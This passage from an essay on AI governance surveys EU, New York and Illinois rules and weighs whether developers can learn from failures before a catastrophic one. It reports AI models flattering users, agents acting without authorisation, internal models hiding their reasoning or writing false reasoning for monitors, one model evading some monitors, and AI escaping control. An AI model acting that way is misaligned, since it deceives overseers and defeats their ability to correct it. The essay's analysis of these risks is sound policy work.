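The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic had revenue of $35 billion in the year to September,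 according to Zvi, so 3% would be about $1 billion. A withdrawal order could take effect almost at once for a hosted model, but it would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a law that requires independent audits.

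| Law | Incentive failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outsiders bear the harm, and buyers can't judge safety | Mainly covers models that developers put on the market |
| Illinois audit law | Buyers can't judge safety, and developers assess themselves | Audits mean less if developers can shop for a lenient auditor |
| RAISE Act | Buyers can't judge safety | Fines of at most $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences |

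None of these laws requires a developer to compensate the people its model harms. Injured people have to rely on general liability law, including the EU's new product liability rules. In the United States, the administration's AI task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies.

### If the first failure is the last

Some of the people most worried about AI think that even good incentives wouldn't be enough, because software makers improved security by learning from break-ins, and AI developers might not be able to learn from their worst failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people will have to align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try". Developers can test their methods only on models too weak to escape their control. A more capable model may behave differently once it is able to escape, and if it does escape, nobody can retrain it.

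For instance, suppose a new kind of system has a 20% chance of a serious failure each year, and people learn enough from each failure to halve that chance. After five failures, it is about 0.6%. Software makers, or at least their customers, could survive those five failures. If nobody recovers from the first failure, the chance never falls below 20%.

The usual reply is that AI has so far failed gradually and visibly. OpenAI undid GPT-4o's flattery within days. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began monitoring all internal use of models with access to tools, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Developers learned from these failures without a catastrophe.

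This reply is right about known failures, but it can't account for hidden ones. Mills's sources claim that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a false version for the monitors. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Anonymous claims are weak evidence, but OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading some monitors lends them some support. Smaller failures also help with a severe one only if it would have a similar cause. The record so far makes a sudden, unprecedented failure look less likely, but it doesn't show how a model would behave if it could escape and knew it could.

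If learning depends on seeing failures, it makes sense to pay people to reveal them. *Security Mindset* suggests offering bounties to insiders who expose risky AI projects, much as software companies pay for reports of vulnerabilities. It says $10,000 probably wouldn't persuade anyone to report a rogue project, but treats a bounty of $1 billion as conceivable.
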